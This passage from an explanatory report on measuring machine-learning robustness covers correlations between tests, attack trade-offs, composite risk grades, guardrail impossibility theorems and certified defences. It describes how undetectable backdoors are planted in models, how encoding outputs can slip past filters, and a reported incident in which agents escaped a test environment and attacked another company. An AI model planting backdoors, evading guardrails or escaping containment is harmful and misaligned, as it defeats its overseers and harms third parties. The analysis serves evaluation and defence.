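Taori and colleagues next looked at whether the models that beat the line on synthetic damage also beat it on new photographs. The correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for the average over image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. A buyer who knows that a model tolerates artificial noise unusually well therefore knows very little about whether it will tolerate new photographs unusually well. Part of the reason may be that hardly any model had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so there was little variation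 for any other test to predict.

Adversarial robustness transferred somewhat to video. Adversarially trained models beat the line by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points on two tests that pick the worst frame from a short stretch of video. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as do an adversarial example and its original. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were still less accurate on those frames than the same network without the training, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points. Robustness to a single corruption, such as blur or a change in brightness, predicted performance on new photographs better than average robustness across all corruptions did. But training on these corruptions did not help much with new photographs, so a measure that predicts performance may still not be a useful target for improvement.

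Only training on much more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, it narrowed the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. One network trained on 300 million pictures had no effective robustness.

Ordinary accuracy, measured on familiar data, is the closest thing to a common quality in these results. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same strong link between ordinary and shifted accuracy in satellite images and wildlife photographs, across different model designs, amounts of data and lengths of training. The link was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for pictures of tissue from different hospitals. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the link, so that models with higher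 ordinary accuracy have lower shifted accuracy. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a line fitted to one collection of models and one shift will serve as the baseline for another.

### Five measures on 500 models

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, funded a Stanford team to study whether other desirable properties go together once accuracy is set aside. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) evaluated more than 500 models on three tasks: recognising animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, classifying land use in satellite images, and detecting cancer in microscope images of tissue. In each case the shifted data came from a real change, such as a new camera, a later year or a different hospital, with some artificial corruption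 as well.

Every model received five scores between 0 and 1:

| Property | How the team scored it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Share of correct answers on new data of the familiar kind |
| Robustness to distribution shift | Accuracy on shifted data divided by ordinary accuracy, averaged over three shifts |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under the four attacks in AutoAttack divided by ordinary accuracy |
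| Calibration | How closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right |
| Detection of foreign inputs | How well the model separates pictures that belong to its task from pictures that don't |

For most pairs of properties, the $R^2$ was below 0.2, so a linear fit on one score explains less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The main exception was that models more robust to distribution shift also tended to be better calibrated, on all three tasks. Accuracy and adversarial robustness were weakly negatively correlated. Robustness to one distribution shift only modestly predicted robustness to another.

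Some training methods improved several properties together, despite these low correlations. Corso and colleagues first sorted the models into seven groups by training method and subtracted each group's average, so a method that raised all five scores would not show up in the correlations. Combining the outputs of a few models improved everything except the detection of foreign inputs. Adapting a network already trained on a large general dataset also brought broad gains. Neither method improved resistance to attack much, and only adversarial training improved it by a large and consistent amount. On the wildlife task, adversarial training also reduced accuracy and robustness to distribution shift.

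CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* summarises the project for policymakers and states that almost all of the modifications improved only one measure at a time. Its example is data augmentation, in which developers add edited copies of the training pictures, and it reports no clear benefit for calibration. The technical paper is more encouraging, as the best models trained with ordinary augmentation improved on every measure except accuracy, and most of all on calibration. The difference may come from looking at the best models of each type instead of all of them.

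Under both accounts, a model's good results on four measures don't reliably predict its result on an untested fifth, and performance in real use is usually untested. CSET concludes that standards bodies would be mistaken to write a single specification or test procedure for reliability.

### Language models and agents

Most of these classifiers are small by current standards, and modern language models are trained on a far wider range of data. CSET thought broader training might make reliable systems easier to build, and found that networks trained on images paired with text performed best. The different kinds of reliability may therefore rise together as general models improve.

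Early evidence on agents, AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps, doesn't show that robustness to one kind of change predicts robustness to another. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measured reliability separately from task success and found only modest overall improvement in reliability over 18 months of model releases. According to a Princeton University summary of the findings, calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but the closely related property of discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks the agent will solve from those it won't, has got worse on some benchmarks.

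An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30% it will fail. Since calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures can diverge, a single number for "knowing its limits" would be hard to interpret. To find out whether a common factor underlies results on a wider set of tests, researchers would need to run all of the tests on many language models, much as Corso and colleagues did with classifiers.

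### When resisting one attack weakens another

Making a classifier robust to one kind of change can also make it less robust to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for an artificial task with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The classifier receives one strong clue, $x_0$, which equals $y$ most of the time, and a large number $d$ of weak clues, each of which is random noise shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the correct class.

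Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues with a lean of 0.02 and noise of standard deviation 1. Any one of them is nearly worthless. But their sum leans by 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that only adds up the weak clues is right about 98% of the time. Now consider two attackers:

- One may change every clue by up to 0.04, which is a limit in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. This attacker can shift the sum by 400 and turn a typical +200 into −200, but can barely touch the strong clue.
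- The other may change the clues by a total of 2, which is a limit in the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. This attacker can flip the strong clue from +1 to −1, but can hardly affect the sum of the others.

A classifier that relies on the strong clue resists the attacker who changes everything slightly and falls to the one who concentrates on a single clue. A classifier that relies on the weak clues does the reverse. One might hope for some clever mixture that does reasonably well against both, and the theorem rules this out. If $R_\infty$ and $R_1$ are a classifier's error rates against the two attackers, then for every possible classifier

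$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_\infty + R_1\big) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A program that ignores the clues and always answers +1 achieves exactly one half. Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical result for small pixel changes and small rotations.

Real pictures are not built like this, and Tramèr and Boneh note that such simple distributions don't necessarily show what is inevitable in practice. They found a milder conflict in real networks. The table gives the accuracy of three networks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may use either $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255 or a limited amount of $\ell_1$ change.

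| Training | Average over the two attacks | Attacker picks the worse attack for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| Against $\ell_\infty$ attacks only | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| Against $\ell_1$ attacks only | 60.0% | 53.1% |
| Against both | 64.1% | 61.1% |

With no conflict, the network trained against both attacks could have reached 66.2% in the last column, so the conflict lowered its score by about five points. This conflict is far weaker than the total conflict in the theorem. The network's two columns are also close together, which means that it classified most pictures correctly under both attacks or under neither. Some pictures seem easier to classify robustly whatever the attack.

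Combining two kinds of change can lower accuracy more than either kind alone. A CIFAR-10 network trained against both pixel changes and small rotations kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one, but only 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller amount of each. Testing a system against each kind of change separately therefore doesn't show how well it handles combinations.

### Ignoring too much

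All these tests assume that a small change leaves the right answer the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied cases where that isn't true. In an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they changed 20 pixels of a "3" so that people read it as a "5". A good classifier should change its answer too, but one trained to disregard small changes may still answer "3".

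A classifier can therefore be too sensitive, changing its answer when the input's meaning hasn't changed, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the meaning has. Training a classifier to avoid the first fault tends to worsen the second. In these experiments, networks that were more robust in the usual sense disagreed with people more often about the altered digits.

One network's developers had proved that it would keep the correct answer on 87% of test digits however an attacker changed them, provided no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers stayed within that limit and altered digits so that people read them differently from the originals. The network agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand, and 12% is about what random guessing among ten digits would achieve. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed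 only that the network's answer would stay the same, and for these images the correct answer had changed.

When the researchers altered digits by hand, raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the share of cases in which people changed their reading from 26% to 88%. The minimal adversarial distance, the score from which CLEVER started, always counts a larger distance as better, but beyond some point, which differs from picture to picture, a larger distance is a defect. A measure of distance that matched human judgement, so that pictures with the same meaning were always closer together than pictures with different meanings, could fix this, but the researchers prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

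They chose MNIST because it is the only vision task on which anyone had achieved robustness to changes this large. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet leaderboards limit changes to many times smaller sizes, so the problem is probably less serious there for now. They expect it to appear on harder tasks as robustness improves.

### What an average decides

Since the scores on different tests don't rise and fall together, someone who wants one number has to combine them, usually as a weighted average. Take two systems:

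| | Score under noise | Score under attack | Equal weights | Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 44 | 67 | 62.4 |
| System B | 70 | 60 | 65 | 64 |

A scores higher overall when noise and attacks are weighted equally, but B moves ahead if attacks get slightly more weight. If $w$ is the weight on noise and $1-w$ is the weight on attacks, A scores $44+46w$ and B scores $60+10w$, so A is ahead whenever $w$ is above 4/9. How much weight noise deserves is a matter of judgement, as it was with fog and snow, and equal weights are no more neutral than any others.

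The weights affect which system ranks first only when the two tests disagree, because a system that does better on both will rank first under any positive weights. The evidence above suggests that robustness tests will often disagree.

Some weights are hard to spot, such as those introduced by dividing a classifier's error rates by a reference network's. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet as the reference and wrote that any other network would do. Any network would put the corruptions on a similar scale, but the choice can change the ranking. Suppose one classifier misclassifies 30% of foggy pictures and 60% of noisy ones, while another misclassifies 40% and 52%. The first has the lower plain average, 45% against 46%. If these error rates are divided by those of a reference network that misclassifies 80% of the foggy pictures and 50% of the noisy ones, the averages become 78.75% and 77%,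 and the second classifier is ahead. The division gives more weight to noise because the reference made fewer errors on it. Changing the strength of an attack can have a similar effect.

Averaging also assumes that strength under one condition makes up for weakness under another. This is reasonable if the system encounters both conditions in known proportions, as a camera might with fog and sunshine, but not if an attacker can choose the condition. The first network in the CIFAR-10 table averaged 44.9%, but such an attacker could bring it down to 16.4%. If we judge each system by its worst score, system A gets 44 and system B gets 60, regardless of how the conditions are weighted.

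Corso and colleagues also averaged their five scores, with equal weights, into a "holistic reliability" score, while acknowledging that the weights should depend on the application and that averaging loses detail. In their results, a simple adjustment called temperature scaling raised the holistic score by improving calibration, one of the five parts. The adjustment makes a model's stated confidence more realistic without changing any of its answers. That is a real improvement, but a reader who saw only the total couldn't tell it from better resistance to attacks.

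Rankings don't depend on anyone's choice of scale, as scores do, but averaging them creates a problem familiar from voting theory. Adding a system that isn't a serious contender can reverse the order of two others, even though neither has changed. Suppose system X comes first and Y second on three tests, and Y comes first and X second on two others. X leads with an average rank of 1.4, against 1.6 for Y. Then someone submits a third system, Z, which does worse than Y on all five tests but better than X on the two that X had lost. X drops to third place on those two, so its average rank becomes 1.8, and Y now leads with 1.6.

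The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that also applies here, with the tests as voters and the systems as candidates. If there are at least three systems, no method of combining the tests' rankings can do all four of these things: produce a consistent overall ranking from any set of individual rankings, put system X above system Y whenever every test does, decide between X and Y only by how the tests rank those two, and not let one test alone determine the result.

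The theorem does not make a fair overall ranking impossible, though it is sometimes read that way. It applies to methods that use only rankings. A weighted average of scores on fixed scales also uses the size of the gaps, and adding Z does not change the scores of X and Y. Someone still has to decide how many points under attack should count as much as one point under noise, which is the same judgement as before. The theorem also does not prevent a buyer with clear priorities from picking the best system for a particular job.

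### Letter grades

Composite scores are still popular, partly for good reasons. In *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, Sima (2025) describes companies that mix general-purpose language models with dozens of specialist ones, and security leaders who have to decide which models to allow. RiskRubric is a public leaderboard meant to help them decide. It scores models on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation (Cloud Security Alliance, *RiskRubric Overview*, 2025). According to the press release, *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard*, the evaluation includes more than 1,000 reliability prompts, more than 200 adversarial security tests, code scans and documentation reviews. Each property gets a score from 0 to 100, and a formula turns the results into an overall score and a grade from A to F.

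If the formula were a plain average, a model with 95 on five properties and 35 on security would get 85, the same as a model with 85 on everything, even though the two would be very different choices for a bank. Robustness is also spread across several of the six properties, and others, such as transparency, don't describe how the model copes with changed conditions. A grade of B is therefore too vague to count as a robustness claim.

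The grade can be defended as a way to screen models early in a decision, not to make the final choice. A company with 200 candidate models can't test each of them properly. If poor grades go mostly to poor models, the company can use the grades to cut the list to ten, and closer testing can correct some of the mistakes. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the grades have proved useful in procurement and governance, but it publishes the leaderboard and so has an interest in their success. In June 2026 it announced a second version for release later in the year.

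The Alliance's example of how to use RiskRubric relies less on the letter grade than on the scores for individual properties. When a developer asks to put a new model into a customer-facing chatbot, the Alliance suggests that the security team check whether the model meets minimum thresholds for reliability and privacy, then add safeguards where a particular score is low. Setting a threshold for each property prevents a high documentation score from making up for a low security score, which the average would allow.

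## Is there a mathematical reason why no general score can exist?

Combining test results into one score takes judgement about how to weight them, but researchers could in principle agree on the weights. A stronger claim is that mathematics rules out a general score. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof that no fixed set of safeguards can protect an AI system from every attack, and computer scientists have published several related theorems. Each theorem's assumptions determine whether it rules out a general score.

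### Networks that hide a puzzle

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of such networks is NP-complete. A typical property is that no picture within a distance of 0.1 of the original fools the classifier.

For an NP-complete problem, checking a proposed solution is quick, but no known method of finding a solution stays quick as the problem grows. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

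The idea of the proof is to disguise a logic puzzle as a network. Suppose a puzzle has a hundred switches and a long list of demands such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 20 is on". A simple version of the construction goes like this:

1. Give the network one input $x$ between 0 and 1 for each switch, where 1 means on and 0 means off.
2. For each demand, compute $\max(0,\,1-a-b-c)$. Here $a$ stands for $x$ if the demand wants its first switch on and for $1-x$ if it wants it off, and $b$ and $c$ do the same for the other two switches. The result is 0 if the switches meet at least one of the three conditions and 1 if they meet none.
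3. For each switch, compute $x-\max(0,\,2x-1)$, which is 0 only if the switch is fully on or fully off.
4. Add up all the results.

None of these terms can be negative, so the network outputs zero only for an input that solves the puzzle. A fast way to check whether a network can output zero would therefore also be a fast way to solve these puzzles, which are NP-complete.

Weng and colleagues, who also proposed the CLEVER score, showed in 2018 that the minimal adversarial distance, measured in the $\ell_1$ norm, is hard even to approximate. Unless NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently, no efficient method can guarantee an answer within a certain factor of the true distance for every network. This factor grows with the size of the network.

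Both results are about the worst case. They imply that any fast method fails on some networks, but the networks in the proof above were built to encode puzzles rather than to do practical tasks such as recognising images. A method could still give good answers for most of the networks that people train. The proof for the digit classifier discussed earlier is one example of such an answer.

### Weaknesses that only their maker can find

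Someone can also deliberately make a network hard to measure. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by altering an application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell guaranteed approvals to rejected customers. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but those will almost certainly not trigger the backdoor.

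One way to build such a backdoor uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can forge one in a reasonable time. The company adds a checker to the model that treats part of every application as a possible signature and overrides the model's decision if the signature is valid. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree. This works for any model, but someone who reads the code might notice the checker.

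The other construction also withstands inspection of the code. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret direction. Adding the secret to any input flips the output of every unit in that layer and so reverses the decision. Someone with all of the network's weights and training data would still have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable to tell the two distributions apart. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for simple ReLU networks and call the construction a proof of concept, because developers normally go on to train all the layers.

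Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, and a dishonest trainer made a backdoored copy of one that no efficient test can distinguish from the original, but in which every input has an adversarial example close by. A correct score for minimal adversarial distance would be high for the original and close to zero for the copy, so comparing the scores would expose the backdoor. Therefore, no efficient score can be correct for both. If testers can only send inputs and look at the outputs, the argument applies to every training method. If they can see inside the model, the proof covers only the simple networks.

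All of this depends on unproven assumptions, though much of modern cryptography depends on similar ones. It also requires a dishonest trainer, so it matters more to a bank that buys a model than to a developer who evaluates its own.

It isn't obvious which number the bank should use. The version with the signature checker has a tiny minimal adversarial distance, but if the original model had no adversarial examples, nobody without the key can efficiently find one in this version. The distance is the relevant figure if the bank worries about the company that trained the model, and the failure of outsiders' attacks is more relevant if it worries about everyone else.

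The bank can sometimes remove the danger without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs, so that two very similar inputs can't get very different results. The guarantee holds no matter who trained the model, but only for changes to the input that are small compared with the noise, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

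### Judging outputs by what they mean

The bank could in principle find the backdoor by trying every possible application, given an impractically long time. But some questions are undecidable, which means no procedure answers them correctly in every case, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

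This matters for guardrails, the filters and rules that developers put around language models to block harmful requests or outputs. Suppose we had a perfect filter for harmful programs and wanted to know whether some program M ever stops. We could write a new program that runs M and then deletes all the user's files. The new program is harmful exactly when M stops, so the filter would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, and therefore no perfect filter can exist.

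Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others don't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the proof, which uses the same trick with an arbitrary behaviour in place of deleting files. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied the theorem to language models, which can output programs and instructions as well as ordinary text.

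Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out exactly when a perfect guardrail is possible. They assume that the model can output any finite string of symbols and that the policy is a fixed set of forbidden strings. A guard that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one then exists if and only if some procedure can decide which outputs are forbidden. If there is no such procedure, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many harmless outputs. Small differences in a policy can decide which case it falls into:

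| Forbidden outputs | Is a perfect guard possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text containing a phrase from a list | Yes | The guard can search for the phrases |
| False statements about adding whole numbers | Yes | A known procedure settles all such statements |
| False statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers | No | Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules it out |
| Programs that take a harmful action within 1,000 steps | Yes | The guard can run the program for 1,000 steps |
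| Programs that ever take a harmful action | No | The guard would solve the halting problem |

A developer can partly avoid the problem in the last row by watching a program while it runs instead of judging it beforehand. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can be perfect if the developer has listed the harmful actions and the monitor sees every action and can stop it in time. Such a monitor doesn't help when the harm lies in the meaning of a text that the program delivers to someone.

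Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, use undecidability to explain why attackers need only one success while defenders have to rule out every attack. Their example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined several vulnerabilities that nobody knew about.

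Kang and Kim prove that no model for proposing attacks can make their automated tester always correct. The tester tries a limited number of attacks on each program. Its reports of successful attacks are always right, because it has run those attacks. But whichever model proposes the attacks, there are infinitely many programs for which the tester reports that no successful attack exists when one does. A better model still makes the measurement more accurate, because it finds more of the existing attacks in the same number of tries.

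### Real systems are finite

The undecidability results depend on programs or outputs having unlimited length. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory. If a model stops after a fixed number of symbols, it has only finitely many possible outputs. Amer and colleagues note that a perfect guard then exists, because it could check each output against a finite list of forbidden ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) also accepts that exact evaluation is possible for restricted designs with inputs of a fixed length.

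The problem is then solvable in principle, but checking every case is still impractical. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) estimates that the number of cases for an agent with $N$ tools, $M$ possible settings for each and $K$ steps grows like $M^{NK}$. With three tools, ten settings and ten steps, that is already $10^{30}$. Verifying a neural network is impractical in the same way, and in both problems some instances may be much easier than the worst.

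Glukhov and colleagues also give an argument that covers outputs of limited length. A user can ask a model to answer in code, so that a filter sees only the coded text. If the user might know any code, every harmless-looking output could encode a harmful one, so a consistent filter has to block everything or nothing. That assumption is very strong, because a code that turns bomb-making instructions into a lemonade recipe might need a codebook that already contains the instructions, in which case the user doesn't need the model. A real attacker would more likely use a general-purpose cipher, and a filter could block unreadable text, though this would also block some harmless outputs.

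### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published the proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and NIST announced it in June. In the announcement, Vassilev says it shows that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Whatever guardrails a system has, some prompt will get through, and attackers only have to find it.

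The argument in the preprint, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, begins with an idealised system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. The guardrails act as a checker, which accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The proof then has four steps:

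1. Pick a large number $n$ and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". There are only finitely many programs of up to $n$ bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Write a program that goes through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some prompt $x$. The program then outputs $x$ and stops.
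3. This program is short. The number $n$ appears in it only once and takes up about $\log_2 n$ bits, and the rest stays the same size as $n$ grows. For a large enough $n$, the whole program is shorter than $n$ bits.
4. If the program ever output a prompt $x$, the statement about $x$ would be false, because a program shorter than $n$ bits had just output it. But the checker accepts only true statements. So it never accepts a statement of this kind, even though infinitely many of them are true.

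Vassilev applies the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to prompts and concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. The statements the checker can't verify are about how long a program must be to output a given prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing that. For example, a policy of blocking every prompt that contains the word "bomb" blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, but a simple text search enforces it perfectly. The policy is a poor one because attackers could ask about bombs without using the word, but we know that from experience with filters, not from the theorem.

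Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. This version has a problem because the search program in step 2 has to include the checker. If the checker is a language model with a billion parameters, it takes up billions of bits, and $n$ has to be larger still. A prompt of a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), at Vassilev's average of four characters each, takes up only about 32 million bits. A program can output a prompt by containing a copy of it, so no prompt within the length limit needs a program anywhere near $n$ bits long, and the statement is false for all of them. Vassilev treats this as a separate case in the proof and counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't accept the statement. But the theorem is supposed to guarantee a true statement that the checker can't verify, and a checker should reject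 a false one.

No detailed critique of the proof seems to have been published so far. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), which uses the same measure of complexity, concludes more modestly that no fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases are complex enough. A cautious system could block the cases it can't certify, which would cause false alarms but wouldn't let attacks through. Amer and colleagues' theorem also leaves this option open. If a policy is undecidable, no guard can avoid both false alarms and missed attacks, but a guard that blocks everything still lets no attack through.

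NIST concludes that organisations should stop treating security as something they can finish before releasing a system. Vassilev recommends that they employ red teams to look for new adversarial prompts before attackers do, and keep updating the guardrails against what those teams find. Since some attacks will succeed anyway, organisations should also prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

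This is sensible advice, and it doesn't depend on the proof. Tramèr and colleagues succeeded against all thirteen defences they attacked, which is a better reason to expect that new attacks will keep working. The advice also affects measurement, because a robustness score describes one version of the guardrails against the attacks known at the time of the test. If developers update the guardrails every week, someone has to keep repeating the test.

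### From the theorems to a score

These theorems show that no score is possible only if we assume that a score must be exact and work for every system. Few useful measurements meet that standard. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct, but Amer and colleagues note that engineers have verified a particular operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer.

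A score can also be an error rate, and undecidability doesn't imply a minimum error rate, as Amer and colleagues show. However people use a language model, some finite list contains all but one in a thousand of its outputs. A guard that passes only the harmless outputs on that list never lets a harmful one through, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one output in a thousand. A longer list would reduce that fraction further. Nobody could write such a list for a real model, but the example shows that the average error can be as small as one likes even when the policy is undecidable.

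A low average does not protect against an attacker who looks for the exceptions. Here Amer and colleagues give a formula. If a share $\alpha$ of all uses comes from attackers, each attack succeeds with probability $\sigma$, and a success causes a loss of at least $\lambda$, then

$$\text{expected loss per use} \;\ge\; \alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

If one use in a hundred is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds and each success costs at least $1,000, the expected loss is at least $1 per use. The theorems don't supply any of these three numbers. A proof that a successful attack exists holds whether finding it takes a minute or a thousand years. The time needed may be most of what matters to a company deciding whether to release a model, and evaluators can estimate it by experiment.

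The theorems support only one of the three meanings of "no simple score", namely that the score is uncomputable, and only in a qualified form. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method finds the exact worst-case robustness of every network, and no method at all can perfectly enforce every policy about the meaning of outputs that have no length limit. The theorems do not show that robustness is undefined, because each one starts from an exact definition, such as a minimal distance or a set of forbidden outputs.

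The theorems also don't show that a score would be uninformative. The backdoor result comes closest, because a good score for a model from an untrusted trainer may reveal nothing about what the trainer can make it do. For ordinary models, the weak correlations between different robustness tests are better evidence against a single number than any of these theorems. None of the theorems covers how much a system loses in a failure or how fast it recovers, so they don't settle how resilience can be measured.

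## What can a proof or a finite number of tests guarantee?

The impossibility theorems do not rule out guarantees about one system under limited conditions. Some of these guarantees come from proofs and others from counting failures in many tests. As long as their conditions hold, these guarantees are more reliable than a leaderboard's robust accuracy.

### Drowning an attack in noise

Certified robustness is a proof, sometimes holding with a stated probability, that no perturbation in a defined set changes a classifier's output. This proof gives a lower bound on the classifier's robustness, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. The best-known certification method for large networks is randomised smoothing. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee for this method that is the strongest possible without more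 information about the network.

The method doesn't certify the network itself. Much like the noise-averaging defence against the bank's backdoor, it builds a new classifier around the network, which returns the network's most common answer over many noisy copies of a picture. To certify one picture:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the bell-curve noise added to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.
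2. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer, say "cat".
3. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it answers "cat" again.
4. From the count, compute a lower bound $p$ on the probability of "cat" for a noisy copy. Set the bound so that it is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
5. If $p$ is above one half, certify "cat" for every change smaller than the radius $R$. Otherwise, give no certificate.

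The radius, measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the centre, below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. With noise of 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. An attacker could change one pixel value by 163 of its 255 brightness steps, or a thousand values by five steps each, and the answer would still be "cat". To get that lower bound, the network has to answer "cat" on about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies.

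The proof looks for the worst network that would still give those counts. In that network, all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the attack. Since 10% of the noisy copies fall beyond it, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the picture, which is a distance of 0.64. An attack moves the whole cloud of noisy copies towards the boundary, and "cat" keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud gets there. The formula assumes that every wrong answer goes to the same rival class. If the wrong answers are spread over several classes, the general version gives a larger radius:

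$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $p_A$ is the lower bound for the top class and $p_B$ an upper bound for the runner-up.

In 2019 no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues tested theirs on 500 of them:

| $\ell_2$ radius | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
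| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Accuracy on unaltered pictures decreases down the table because larger radii need more noise, which obscures the picture as well as the attack. Certifying a single photograph took 110 seconds. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 are classified as "cat", the formula gives a radius of no more than about 3.8 times the noise level.

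### Certification since 2019

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues had to train theirs on noisy pictures. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues avoided this by using a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 rose to 71%.

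Removing the noise doesn't restore the original picture exactly. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, showed that errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise leave the classifier with pictures unlike those it learned from. They searched for the noise that causes the most confusion, trained the classifier on the results, and claim the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), voting over five cleaned-up versions of each noisy picture, instead of using one, raised certified accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy. Voting makes the answers on easy pictures more consistent, and more consistent answers give stronger certificates.

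These radii are small. An attacker limited to an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 who spreads the change evenly over an ImageNet picture can move each pixel value by only a third of one brightness step. RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard allows four steps per value, which can add up to an $\ell_2$ distance of about 6. A certificate at 0.5 therefore does not cover most of the attacks on that leaderboard.

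### Proofs about the network itself

Formal verification checks the unmodified network without random sampling. A verifier takes a network and a property, such as "no picture within this distance of the original gets a different answer", and searches for a proof or a counterexample. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so verifiers rely on shortcuts that work on some networks, but they run out of time on others.

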